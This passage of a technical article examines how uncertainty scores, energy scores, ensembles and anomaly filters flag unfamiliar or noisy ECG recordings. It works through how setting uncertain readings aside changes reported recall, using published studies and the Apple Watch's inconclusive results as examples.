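The softmax probability of the diagnosis with the largest slope therefore approaches 1, and the entropy approaches 0. If there are two diagnoses and the gap between their logits is $0.5t$, the leading probability is 0.88 at $t=4$ and 0.993 at $t=10$. The entropy falls from 1 bit at $t=0$ to 0.53 and then to 0.06. Each sigmoid output likewise approaches 0 or 1 unless its slope is exactly zero.

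The proof applies to extreme inputs, such as an electrode artefact many times larger than a heartbeat. Its relevance depends on how the software prepares the signal. Elul and colleagues clipped extreme values and divided each signal by its largest value, which cancels simple amplification. Other systems scale all recordings by the same amount, so an unusually large one stays large. The proof does not apply to a clean ECG of a disease the model has never seen, because the voltages are ordinary. The danger with such an ECG is that the model has to choose among the diagnoses it knows.

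The result also affects ensembles, because every ReLU member becomes certain far from the training data. If the members become certain of different diagnoses, their average has high entropy, which flags the recording. If they agree, entropy and mutual information are both close to zero.

### A clean ECG with high entropy

High entropy doesn't show that a recording is unfamiliar, either. Cardiologists diagnose complete bundle branch block when the QRS complex lasts at least 120 milliseconds, along with other signs. Suppose a clean ECG has a QRS of almost exactly 120 milliseconds, and the training data contain hundreds like it, some labelled as a block and some not. Every member of a good ensemble gives a probability of about 0.5, so predictive entropy is near its maximum of 1 bit and mutual information is near zero.

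This ECG should probably go to a cardiologist because its diagnosis is in doubt. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that high uncertainty in ECG classification goes with low agreement between the network and the cardiologist. But the recording is not an outlier, and neither a better electrode nor more training data would settle the diagnosis. If a hospital used predictive entropy to search for unseen diseases, it would flag many borderline ECGs like this one and miss the confidently mislabelled paced rhythm.

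### Energy scores

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so they discard how high the scores are. An energy score keeps that information:

$$E=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The paced recording, with scores of 6, 1, 0 and 0, has an energy of −6.0. A textbook left bundle branch block might score 12, 7, 6 and 6. The gaps between the scores are the same, so both recordings have the same probabilities and entropy, but the second has an energy of −12.0. A cut-off between the two energies would flag the paced recording, provided that unfamiliar recordings do get lower scores overall.

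Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, combined the energy score with ReAct, which caps the values in the network's last hidden layer. The cap also keeps the scores from growing without limit, as they do in the ReLU proof. The team cut ECGs into 260-millisecond windows, trained a network on some types of heartbeat and tested whether the energy score detected the types they had left out.

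In two tests on the MIT-BIH database, the method's AUC for detecting unseen beats was 0.97 and 0.85, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for softmax confidence. Both parts of the method contributed in the harder test, where energy alone reached 0.54 and the cap alone 0.72. On a second database, INCART, the method's AUC was 0.70. Softmax confidence scored 0.14 there, so the network was usually more confident about unseen beats than familiar ones.

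The unseen type in that test was the atrial premature beat, which differs from a normal beat largely because it comes early. A 260-millisecond window is too short to show this timing, which may explain why the network confidently misclassified the beat. Even the energy method was of little practical use on INCART, where its false positive rate was 100% when the true positive rate was fixed at 95%. Yu and colleagues also chose the cap using a test set that contained unseen beats, and they tested on only ten MIT-BIH patients. The results of 0.97 and 0.85 are therefore probably optimistic.

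### Outside hospitals and unseen diseases

Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, ran a broader comparison on twelve-lead ECGs. They trained networks to recognise nine diagnoses in a Chinese dataset, then tested them on 687 held-out recordings from the same source, 4,301 recordings from Georgia in the United States, and the German PTB-XL dataset. They compared five methods: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, an ensemble whose members were trained on different random samples of the data, and the Laplace approximation, which estimates how far the network's weights could vary and still fit the training data.

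Every method was less accurate on unfamiliar recordings. The deep ensemble's F1 was 0.86 on the Chinese recordings, 0.74 on the American ones and 0.56 on PTB-XL. Part of the drop on PTB-XL came from its labels. The version used in the study had merged "normal ECG" with "sinus rhythm", which means only that the heartbeat starts in the usual place and is common in sick patients too. On a subset with consistent labels, F1 rose to 0.70. No uncertainty score could have revealed this problem, because it was in the labels rather than the signal.

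The single network also became overconfident. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.047 on the home source to about 0.12 on both outside sources, while the deep ensemble's stayed below 0.05. The highest class probability was the best score for ranking predictions by their risk of error on the home source, but scores based on disagreement between ensemble members did better on the outside sources.

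Barandas and colleagues tested unseen diseases using PTB-XL recordings with signs of a heart attack or of hypertrophy (thickened or enlarged heart chambers). Neither condition was among the nine training diagnoses. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing these recordings from the familiar Chinese ones.

| Method and score | Heart attack | Hypertrophy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, predictive entropy | 0.767 | 0.703 |
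| Single network, energy | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.767 | 0.717 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| Deep ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.794 | 0.764 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.751 | 0.787 |

The deep ensemble did best, and its results depended little on the choice of score. With dropout, the choice was decisive. Mutual information was useless for flagging heart attacks, because the dropout runs disagreed slightly less on these unseen recordings than on the familiar ones. Energy scores were very effective in two of Yu and colleagues' tests, but here they were no better than entropy.

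These AUCs may also overstate how well every method works. The recordings of unseen diseases came from Germany and the familiar recordings from China, so a score could separate them by differences between the devices or the patients. A fairer test would take both groups from one source.

Barandas and colleagues then chose a cut-off on the variance between ensemble members that flagged 15% of the training recordings. The same cut-off flagged 21% of the held-out Chinese recordings, 32% of the PTB-XL subset and 39% of the American recordings. Among diseases absent from training, it flagged 63% of the heart attack recordings and 67% of the hypertrophy recordings. The network therefore still returned a prediction for about 810 of the 2,214 recordings with signs of a heart attack, although it had no output for that diagnosis.

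### One disease withheld at a time

In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (November 2026), Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues avoided confusing disease with data source by using only PTB-XL, whose recordings fall into one normal class and four disease groups. For each disease group in turn, they removed every training recording with that label and tested whether different scores could pick out the withheld disease among the test recordings.

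Two of the methods, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, obtained their uncertainty from the diagnostic network. The others were anomaly filters, separate networks that learn what acceptable recordings look like and never see an anomaly in training. The acceptable recordings included the known diseases as well as healthy ECGs. The filters work in different ways:

- Deep SVDD converts each recording into a point and learns to place acceptable ones close to a fixed centre. Its score is the squared distance from that centre.
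- Autoencoders compress a recording and rebuild it. Their score is the error in the rebuilt version.
- Masked detection replaces a few values with random ones and reconstructs the originals from the rest of the trace. It repeats this until it has tested every point.
- Normalising flows estimate how probable the recording is, given the acceptable ones.

The table gives the best average AUC over five training runs.

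| Withheld disease group | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 (normalising flow) |
| Conduction disturbance | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 (Deep SVDD) |
| Changes in the ST segment or T wave | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 (normalising flow) |
| Heart attack | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 (masked detection) |

No method was good at all four, and a method with an AUC of 0.70 still ranks three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Filters did better on hypertrophy and conduction disturbances, and the diagnostic networks did better on ST and T-wave changes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may rebuild an unfamiliar disease quite accurately, so that its error stays low, while disagreement between networks may respond to changes that matter for diagnosis. They did not test either explanation.

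Small differences between filters should not guide a purchase, because the ranking can change from one study to the next. In *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), Deep SVDD was the best filter for withheld heart attacks, scoring 0.69 to masked detection's 0.67. In the group's 2026 study, masked detection scored 0.70 and Deep SVDD 0.67.

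### Why the study used mutual information

Ibrahim and colleagues scored dropout and ensembles by mutual information, summed over the diagnoses, instead of by predictive entropy. They say they chose it because it detected anomalies better in their preliminary tests, though the paper gives no figures. In theory, mutual information also excludes uncertainty that all members share, so it does not flag the clean ECG on the border of bundle branch block, which predictive entropy does flag.

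Barandas and colleagues found the opposite with dropout, with 0.77 for entropy and 0.45 for mutual information on heart attacks. One possible cause is the placement of dropout. Ibrahim and colleagues put it throughout the layers that extract features, so the runs could differ in how they processed the signal, whereas Barandas and colleagues kept an existing network's dropout layers. Runs that differ too little can't disagree much, however unfamiliar the recording is. The two studies together give no general rule, so a developer would have to compare both scores on the network in question.

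### Putting a filter in front of the network

In a second experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether rejecting unsuitable recordings improved decisions overall. They again withheld one disease group at a time and also added electrode-movement noise to about 16.5% of the test recordings. They counted a decision as correct if the system rejected a recording with noise or the withheld disease, or if it accepted a suitable recording and got all four remaining diagnoses right.

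The two-stage system runs Deep SVDD first and passes a recording to the diagnostic network only if the anomaly score is low enough. It raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points compared with the same network diagnosing every recording. This gain comes from being able to reject recordings at all, which dropout and ensembles can also do. The gap between the filter and those methods was much smaller. The table shows each method's share of correct decisions and energy use per ten-second recording on a small wearable processor, both at the method's best cut-off.

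| Withheld disease group | Filter, then one network | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 65.0%, 7.0 mJ | 60.1%, 52.5 mJ | 63.0%, 17.5 mJ |
| Conduction disturbance | 65.1%, 6.8 mJ | 60.9%, 52.5 mJ | 63.3%, 17.5 mJ |
| ST or T-wave changes | 61.6%, 5.4 mJ | 62.8%, 52.5 mJ | 62.4%, 8.8 mJ |
| Heart attack | 62.6%, 1.9 mJ | 62.5%, 52.5 mJ | 61.6%, 8.8 mJ |

Against dropout, the filter's advantage ranged from 4.9 points to a deficit of 1.2. Its clearer benefit is energy. Write $E_f$ for the energy the filter uses, $E_c$ for one run of the diagnostic network, $r$ for the share of recordings the filter rejects and $K$ for the number of dropout runs or ensemble members. The average energy per recording is

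$$E_{\text{filter}}=E_f+(1-r)E_c \qquad E_{\text{repeated}}=KE_c$$

Dropout and ensembles can reject a recording only after all $K$ runs, whereas the filter skips the diagnostic run for any recording it rejects. One run of the network uses 1.75 mJ, so 30 dropout runs use 52.5 mJ. However, the filter used more energy than a single run without rejection, since even its most efficient version used 1.9 mJ.

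Energy matters most on a patch or watch that checks the heart every ten seconds. With a larger diagnostic network, dropout on the same processor took 41 to 61 seconds for each ten-second recording, too slow to keep up. A chip component designed for neural networks cut the 52.5 mJ to 3.9 mJ. With that component and a limit of 10 mJ, dropout spotted withheld diseases slightly better than Deep SVDD, with an average AUC of 0.703 against 0.700. The study did not include methods that estimate uncertainty in a single run, such as Dirichlet networks, which could remove much of the filter's advantage. Two of the four researchers work for NXP, which makes the chip.

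The main weakness is that the researchers chose the cut-offs on the test data, trying every rejection rate and reporting the best. They had also picked the network designs from test results. A hospital has to fix its cut-off before the patients arrive, so it should expect fewer correct decisions than the researchers reported. They used the same rule for all three methods, but the ranking of the methods might not hold on new patients.

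The measure of success also gives the same credit for setting aside a recording of a heart attack as for diagnosing it, so a system could score well and still leave many sick patients waiting for a doctor.

### Noise

Severe noise was much easier for the filters to detect than disease. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on 18 long single-lead recordings made during daily life. They counted a ten-second window as too noisy if experts had marked at least one second of it as unreadable. All five filters reached an AUC of at least 0.97, and an autoencoder reached 0.99 using less than 0.1 mJ per window.

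The researchers did not run dropout or ensembles on this task, because the recordings had no diagnoses for a network to predict, so the result does not show that filters detect noise better than entropy does. The result also concerns severe noise, since the test counted traces as acceptable when they were clear enough to show each QRS complex but too distorted to show a raised ST segment.

Evidence on uncertainty and noise comes from pulse sensors rather than ECGs. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* used 260,000 simulated signals of 25 seconds, most with an added artefact of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. One AF detector was a neural network that processed the raw signal, and the other used measures of pulse irregularity and an index of signal quality.

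The worst artefact imitated a sensor shifting on the skin. Twelve seconds of it cut the raw-signal network's recall for AF from 92% to 40%. Conformal prediction, a method that sets cut-offs from labelled cases, marked only 6% of the network's answers as uncertain, up from 3% on clean signals. The network's predictive entropy under Monte Carlo dropout also varied little with the length of the artefact, so these scores would have given a hospital little warning that the network was missing most AF cases.

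The other detector's recall fell too, from 94% to 63%, but conformal prediction marked 34% of its answers as uncertain, up from 7%. The signal-quality index may have helped, although the detectors differed in other ways. Both had learned from only 34 patients and the artefacts were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to real watches or to ECGs. The results still show that recall can fall sharply without a large rise in reported uncertainty, so it is worth checking signal quality separately.

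### Recognising a new source

A new device or hospital can produce clean recordings of familiar diseases, which a noise filter or a test for unseen diseases may not flag. Elul and colleagues added a part to their network that learned to tell the training datasets apart, and used it to judge whether a new recording came from a familiar source. When they tuned it to reject 95% of recordings from datasets the network had never seen, it accepted only 40% of recordings from familiar datasets. The hospital that supplied the training data would therefore get no answer for more than half of its recordings.

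The strict setting also excluded some rhythms more than others. It left the network only 146 of about 5,800 test segments with ventricular tachycardia (2.5%), compared with 59% of those with AF. Strongly abnormal rhythms may resemble a foreign dataset more than ordinary rhythms do, and they are often the ones that matter most. With the check turned off, however, the network's false alarm rates exceeded the limit the researchers had set.

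For a new source, the proportion of recordings flagged can be more informative than any single flag. In the study by Barandas and colleagues, that proportion rose from 21% on recordings from the training source to 39% on the American ones. A hospital that saw such a jump after buying new ECG machines would have reason to test the software on its own patients before relying on it. A steady proportion would be weaker evidence that the software was working well, because the pulse-sensor network's uncertainty rose only slightly as its recall fell sharply.

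### What a flag means for the patient

A flag means that this network should not interpret this recording, not that the patient is well. Software that shows a rejected recording as a blank or a green tick makes that mistake more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues write that a correctly rejected recording with an unseen disease "remains clinically unresolved", so someone still has to find out what is wrong with the patient.

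What to do with a flagged ECG depends on why it was flagged. If the trace is noisy, a nurse can reattach the electrodes and repeat the recording, unless the patient's symptoms are too urgent to wait. If the trace is clean but shows a disease absent from the training data, repeating it would only produce another flag, so it should go to a cardiologist, and the network's probabilities may be meaningless. A borderline ECG should also go to a cardiologist, who may still find the probabilities useful. A single uncertainty score does not distinguish between these cases, so staff have a better chance of choosing correctly if the software also reports signal quality and an anomaly score.

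Someone also needs time to review the rejected recordings. At the rejection rates that gave the two-stage system its best results, 22% to 35%, a wearable would reject between 1,900 and 3,000 of the 8,640 ten-second windows in a day. A real patient's total could be lower, because the test set deliberately included many unsuitable recordings, but no clinic could review even a few hundred a day for each patient. When noise is brief, the wearable can wait for a cleaner window before it alerts anyone. But a rhythm absent from the training data that lasts for hours would keep triggering rejections, so the software needs a rule for sending persistent rejections to a clinician.

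Flagged recordings can also help improve the network. Barandas and colleagues trained their ensemble further on outside recordings in batches of 400, choosing the most uncertain ones each time. This raised performance faster than choosing at random. After about 2,000 recordings, the ensemble did nearly as well on the new source as on its original one, where its performance did not drop. A cardiologist has to label each recording before it can be used for training, so having one review the flagged recordings also provides those labels.

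## Setting uncertain readings aside: what happens to recall

Suppose a model reads the ECGs of 100 patients with AF. If it has to answer every time, it finds 90 of them and misses 10. If it instead sets aside every recording whose predictive entropy is above some cut-off, it sets aside 30 of the 100, including 8 of the 10 it would have missed. It answers the other 70, finding 68 and missing 2.

The recall of this system depends on what happens to the 30 patients without an answer:

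| What the figure describes | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers every recording | 90/100 | 90% |
| Answered cases only | 68/70 | 97% |
| All patients, nobody follows up | 68/100 | 68% |
| All patients, a reviewer catches 95% of those set aside | (68 + 28.5)/100 | 96.5% |
| All patients, every recording set aside counts as an alarm | (68 + 30)/100 | 98% |

With the same software and the same patients, a paper could report 97% recall for AF while a clinic finds only 68% of its AF patients. The 97% excludes patients whose readings were set aside as uncertain, including 22 whom the model would have diagnosed correctly if it had been made to answer.

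### When setting aside helps

Write $s$ for the share of sick patients whose recordings the system sets aside and $r_A$ for recall on answered cases. Write $r_S$ for the recall the model would have had on the patients set aside if it had answered, and $h$ for the share of them that follow-up finds. Then

$$R_{\text{model alone}}=(1-s)\,r_A+s\,r_S \qquad R_{\text{with follow-up}}=(1-s)\,r_A+s\,h$$

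and the difference between the two is

$$R_{\text{with follow-up}}-R_{\text{model alone}}=s\,(h-r_S)$$

Setting recordings aside therefore raises recall over all patients only if follow-up finds more of those patients than the model would have found. In the example, $r_S$ is 22/30, so follow-up has to find more than 73%. This can be difficult because $h$ depends on both the chance that someone reads the recording in time and the chance that the reader recognises the condition. If reviewers recognise 95% of cases but reach only 70% of the flagged recordings in time, $h$ is about 67%. Recall over all patients is then 88%, which is lower than with no flag.

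The first formula also shows that recall on answered cases goes up when $r_S$ is below the model's overall recall. If the system set recordings aside at random, $r_S$ and recall on answered cases would both be 90%.

### The curve of recall against answer rate

A stricter entropy cut-off sets more recordings aside. Here is the same example at five cut-offs, with invented counts:

| AF patients answered | Misses among them | Recall on answered cases | Recall over all, no follow-up | Recall over all, reviewer catches 95% |
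|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90 | 6 | 93% | 84% | 93.5% |
| 70 | 2 | 97% | 68% | 96.5% |
| 40 | 1 | 97.5% | 39% | 96% |
| 0 | none | undefined | 0% | 95% |

As the answer rate falls, recall on answered cases usually rises, but it becomes unreliable once few sick patients are left among them. If nobody follows up the readings set aside, recall over all patients can only fall. If a reviewer reads them, recall rises to a peak and then falls to the reviewer's own 95% at an answer rate of zero, where the reviewer reads everything. Past the peak, the system is handing over patients it would have diagnosed more reliably than the reviewer does.

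The answer rate is a share of all recordings, most of which usually come from healthy people, so it can stay high even when the system sets aside many recordings from sick people. If a system screens 10,000 people, 100 of them with AF, and sets aside the recordings of 30 people with AF and 470 without, its answer rate is 95%, but 30% of the people with AF get no answer. Studies should report the answer rate separately for people with and without the condition, but few do.

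*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical screening slides, describes the standard practice of plotting the error rate among the cases the model answers against the answer rate, then summarising the curve by the area under it. This gives one number without requiring a cut-off, but the curve does not plot recall. For a rare condition, the error rate mostly reflects how the model classifies healthy people.

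High accuracy on the predictions a model keeps can hide missed cases. *Neural network-based prediction of atrial fibrillation at discharge following cardiac surgery* describes a model that predicts which patients will leave hospital in atrial fibrillation (AF), a different task from reading an ECG. The model withheld a prediction for 30.1% of patients, and 99.2% of the predictions it did make were correct. But only 42 patients (2.2%) left hospital in AF, so predicting "no AF" for everyone would have been right 97.8% of the time. The model was wrong for about 11 patients. If all 11 were missed cases of AF, it would have missed about a quarter of the patients who had the condition.

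Comparing two systems only on the cases they answer is also unfair if one answers less often. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) makes this point about defibrillators that analyse the heart rhythm during chest compressions. Its system withholds a decision when two networks disagree. The paper counts the undecided segments in its results and compares the system with other ways of withholding a decision at the same answer rate.

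### Half the recordings set aside

Bench published counts for AF detection from pulse sensors (not ECGs), so we can do the same calculation on real recordings. The model classified 15,377 recordings, 5,797 of them with AF. Bench set aside the half with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, which are the recordings with the highest predictive entropy when the question is yes-or-no. The table gives the results for the original signals and after adding random noise.

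| | Original signals | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, every recording answered | 40% | 51% |
| Recall on answered cases | 66% | 64% |
| Recall over all patients' recordings, no follow-up | 21% | 31% |
| Share of missed AF that was set aside | 81% | 65% |
| Share of false alarms that was set aside | 90% | 38% |
| Specificity, every recording answered | 96% | 61% |
| Specificity on answered cases | 99% | 52% |

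The flag worked well on the original signals. It set aside 82% of all errors, and a reviewer would have had to recognise only 28% of the flagged AF recordings to do better than the model. But if nobody had reviewed the flagged recordings, recall over all recordings would have halved.

On the noisy signals, the flag set aside 3,280 of 6,613 errors (50%), no better than picking half the recordings at random. Recall on answered cases still rose from 51% to 64%, so reporting recall alone would make the flag look useful. But specificity on those cases fell from 61% to 52%, because the model made most of its false alarms with high confidence.

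Bench scores only the recordings that the model kept, assuming that a wearable can repeat a measurement at almost no cost, and describes this as a simplified scenario. It also tests a rule that sets recordings aside based on expected cost instead of uncertainty.

### The share of errors that a flag catches

The error-catching rate is the share of a model's errors that the flag sets aside. In the opening example, the flag catches 8 of the 10 missed AF cases, or 80%. Researchers call this rate "uncertainty sensitivity", which makes it easy to confuse with recall, but recall is a share of the sick patients. A model that misses 2 of 100 sick patients and flags neither has a recall of 98% and an error-catching rate of zero for missed cases.

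Asgharnezhad, Tabarisaadi and colleagues (2026), in *UCTECG-Net*, measured the error-catching rate of a network that classifies single heartbeats from the raw trace and from a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time. They sorted predictions by whether they were correct and whether they were certain, using predictive entropy to judge certainty. The error-catching rate is the share of incorrect predictions that were uncertain.

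On the MIT-BIH heartbeats, the flag caught 23% of the errors with Monte Carlo dropout, 37% with a deep ensemble and 40% with the two combined. On the second dataset, which has only normal and abnormal beats, it caught 30%, 36% and 41%. Even with the two methods combined, about three in five errors were still treated as confident answers.

The paper emphasises a different measure, uncertainty accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or incorrect and uncertain. The ensemble scored 98.51% on MIT-BIH. This measure is a poor guide to how well the uncertainty flag works, because it can be higher when nothing is flagged. The network classified 98.65% of the beats correctly, so it would have scored 98.65% with no flags at all. The actual flag scored lower because it marked 141 correct predictions and only 110 errors.

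Comparing networks by error-catching rate alone is misleading too. These are the paper's results on 21,892 MIT-BIH beats with dropout and ensembles combined. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes a signal step by step. (The published table swaps two column headings, for flagged errors and flagged correct answers, but its percentages agree with the counts used here.)

| Network | Errors | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Answer rate | Errors left among the answers |
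|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 457 | 329 (72%) | 2,012 | 89.3% | 128 |
| Convolutional network | 658 | 434 (66%) | 870 | 94.0% | 224 |
| Transformer | 294 | 113 (38%) | 219 | 98.5% | 181 |
| UCTECG-Net | 298 | 120 (40%) | 168 | 98.7% | 178 |

The LSTM makes more errors than UCTECG-Net, but fewer of them remain after uncertain beats are set aside, because it flags eight times as many beats. UCTECG-Net might well do better if both models set aside the same share of beats, but the published results do not include that comparison.

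The totals also don't show which errors got through. The paper's breakdown by beat type adds up to the ensemble's 296 errors, and 200 of those were abnormal beats labelled normal. The ensemble flagged only 110 errors of any kind as uncertain, so it confidently called at least 90 abnormal beats normal. The network's reported recall of 98.58% is an average weighted by class size, and recall was 76% (422 of 556) for beats that start early in the upper part of the heart.

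Barandas and colleagues report the share of errors caught on whole twelve-lead recordings. The ensemble cut-off from the previous section caught more than half the errors on every source. The last two rows are calculated from their published rates.

| | Same source as training | United States | PTB-XL subset (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 79% | 62% | 68% |
| Share of errors caught | 58% | 66% | 55% |
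| F1, every recording answered | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| F1 on answered cases | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Error rate, every recording answered | 20% | 35% | 39% |
| Error rate on answered cases | 11% | 19% | 25% |

After uncertain recordings are set aside, the F1 results on the American data are nearly as good as the original results on familiar data. This required setting aside almost four in ten recordings, and about one in five of the ensemble's remaining predictions was still wrong.

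### Eleven methods on Holter recordings

Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*, compared 11 uncertainty methods on Holter recordings, all using the same 18-layer network to classify ten-second windows as AF or not. They trained one set of models on a dataset of 84 patients, then tested them on held-out patients from that dataset and on 23 patients from a separate one, MIT-BIH-AF. The table shows the single network and five of the methods.

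| Method | Recall, training source | Specificity, training source | Recall, outside source | Specificity, outside source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.0% | 94.1% | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.6% | 97.8% | 88.7% | 60.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 83.4% | 97.8% | 89.5% | 60.4% |
| Batch-ensemble | 95.1% | 98.8% | 87.2% | 63.2% |
| Packed-ensemble | 99.6% | 99.4% | 95.3% | 58.1% |
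| Laplace approximation, last layer | 92.3% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 75.6% |

Batch-ensembles and packed-ensembles can replace a deep ensemble and use fewer computing resources. The members of a batch-ensemble share most of their weights, and a packed-ensemble divides one network into several small independent ones. Rahman and colleagues recommend both.

On outside data, specificity fell the most, from at least 93% to between 58% and 76% across the 11 methods. The packed-ensemble had the lowest specificity there, with about 17,600 false alarms among 42,041 windows without AF, although it was the best method on the original data. The plain network beat every method except the Laplace approximation. The near-perfect result on the original data also calls for caution because it comes from a tenth of 84 patients, or about eight people. On a larger dataset of 152 patients, recall was 93.7% for the packed-ensemble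 and 93.6% for the single network.

In the rejection test, Rahman and colleagues set aside every window whose highest class probability was below a cut-off, which they raised from 0.55 to 0.95. F1 on the remaining windows rose with the cut-off. Batch- and packed-ensembles set aside the fewest windows. Several other methods set aside many windows that contained AF, which the researchers recognise as a risk to patients.

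The rejected windows appear only in a chart, which covers test patients from the training source. There are no rejection results for outside data, where the flag matters most. A low rejection rate is fine for a model that is right 99% of the time, but a model that raises a false alarm on four healthy windows in ten should reject more. The benchmark does not show how many of the 17,600 false alarms any cut-off would have caught.

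Setting aside a window also does less harm than setting aside a patient. Someone who is in AF for hours produces thousands of windows, and the system needs to classify only some of them. But a 30-second episode fills only three, and noise or an unusual signal could affect all three.

### The missing share in a 2025 result

In *A Novel Deep Ensemble Method for Selective Classification of Electrocardiograms*, Argha, Alinejad-Rokny and colleagues (2024) detected atrial fibrillation in short single-lead ECGs of the kind people record at home. Setting aside the recordings on which the ensemble had low confidence raised recall on the rest from 83.5% to 92.8% and specificity from 98.4% to 99.7%.

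The abstract does not give the share of recordings set aside, but the two recall figures imply that it was at least 10% for AF. Without setting any aside, the ensemble finds 83.5 of every 100 AF recordings. For recall on the recordings it answers to reach 92.8%, no more than 90 of the 100 can remain, since 83.5/90 is 92.8%. Setting aside 10% would be enough only if the ensemble would have missed every one of those recordings.

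A real flag also sets aside recordings that the model would have classified correctly. If it flagged correct detections and misses in the same proportion as in the opening example (22 to 8), it would have to set aside about 48% of AF recordings to produce the same rise. Without follow-up of the flagged recordings, recall over all patients would then be 48%, against 83.5% in the best case, and the headline result is compatible with both figures.

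Recall has little room to rise in models that already catch nearly every case. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* describes an ensemble that sorts alerts from pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, with almost perfect recall for fast atrial rhythms. Its performance improved further when it answered only at probabilities above 95%. Most of that gain probably came from recognising noise and other false signals, on which its results had varied between hospitals.

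### "Inconclusive" on a watch

The Apple Watch is a widely used ECG system that sets some readings aside. It can report AF or a normal rhythm, but also a heart rate too high or low to classify, an inconclusive result or a poor recording. *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram* (Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 74 patients in Amsterdam who had come for cardioversion, a controlled shock that restores a normal rhythm. The study compared 129 watch recordings, taken before or after the shock, with twelve-lead ECGs.

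| Watch result | AF on twelve-lead ECG | Normal rhythm on twelve-lead ECG |
|---|---|---|
| AF | 43 | 0 |
| Normal rhythm | 3 | 47 |
| No classification | 19 | 17 |

Among answered cases, AF recall is 43/46 (93.5%) and specificity is 100%. Across all recordings, recall is 43/65 (66%) and specificity is 73%, because every unclassified recording counts as an error.

How studies treat unclassified recordings may explain much of the disagreement between studies of the Apple Watch. Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues cite Apple's own validation, which left out unclassified recordings and reported 98.5% recall. They also cite an independent study of patients who had just had heart surgery, which counted unclassified recordings as errors and found 41% recall. In that study, 31% of recordings were inconclusive. The patients in the two studies were also very different.

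Patients using a watch can easily follow up an unclear reading by recording again. When those with an inconclusive or poor recording tried a second time, the share of such results fell from 25% to 12%, and recall on answered cases rose slightly to 94.6%. A third attempt reduced the share only to 9% and produced the first false alarms, lowering specificity on answered cases from 100% to 96.5%. Recordings that fail twice are probably hard to classify, and forcing an answer from them reintroduces errors. The researchers recommend repeating the recording once.

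These patients had staff beside them, a practice run and an arm resting on a table. Unclassified results may be more common at home.

### How good is the reviewer?

Most proposals for setting uncertain ECGs aside assume that a doctor will read them. Vranken, van de Leur and colleagues (2021) examined this assumption early on in *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*. They compared six uncertainty methods on 526,656 ECGs from three datasets, and the best ones estimated both data and model uncertainty. They then simulated a clinic that refers uncertain ECGs to a doctor, tightening the cut-off until performance reached a clinically acceptable level. Accuracy rose as the system referred more ECGs.

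They also found that cardiologists agreed with each other less on the ECGs that the model was uncertain about. This supports the uncertainty score, since it picks out recordings that experts also find hard. But it also means that $h$, the share of set-aside patients whom follow-up finds, will usually be lower than the same doctors' recall on ordinary ECGs. For example, doctors who catch 95% of AF on typical ECGs will usually catch less than that when they review only difficult ones.

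The Amsterdam watch study measured that drop. Two physicians read the 36 recordings that the watch had not classified. Their agreement was 0.58 on these recordings and 0.69 on all the watch recordings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They recognised AF in 15 of the 19 AF recordings among the 36 (79%), called three normal and could not read one. Their readings raised recall over all AF recordings from 66% to 89%. They also diagnosed AF in 3 of the 17 patients with a normal rhythm, whereas the watch had raised no false alarms on its first attempt.

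If the reviewer catches 79% instead of 95%, recall over all patients in the opening example is 91.7%, only 1.7 points above the model alone. A single-lead trace is harder to read than a twelve-lead one, so a hospital reviewer might do better. Nineteen recordings are also too few to estimate the 79% precisely.

Reviewers cannot read some recordings. Clinicians reviewing 984 intensive-care segments for Chen and colleagues declined to label 87 of them, 85 because of noise. Following up on such a recording requires a new one, so $h$ depends on whether anyone goes back to the patient.

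### Workload and delay

In a screening programme of 10,000 people, 1% of them with AF, the watch might leave 29% of those with AF and 27% of the others unclassified, as in Amsterdam. Reviewers would then receive about 2,660 recordings, 29 of which contain AF. At 79% recall, they would find 23 of these patients, one for every 116 recordings.

Home monitoring programmes already work at a larger scale. *Can eHealth programs for cardiac arrhythmias be scaled-up* analyses 111,949 recordings from a hand-held device. The device labelled 17,693 of them, or 16%, as neither AF nor normal. Reading these would take 295 hours at one minute each. The study excluded them when it compared the device with the telemonitoring team, so its results cover only recordings the device labelled AF or normal. *Atrial fibrillation detection in outpatient electrocardiogram monitoring* estimated in 2021 that personal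 devices were producing hundreds of thousands of ECGs a day. If 16% of every 100,000 needed a minute of reading, 33 people would each need to spend an eight-hour day on them.

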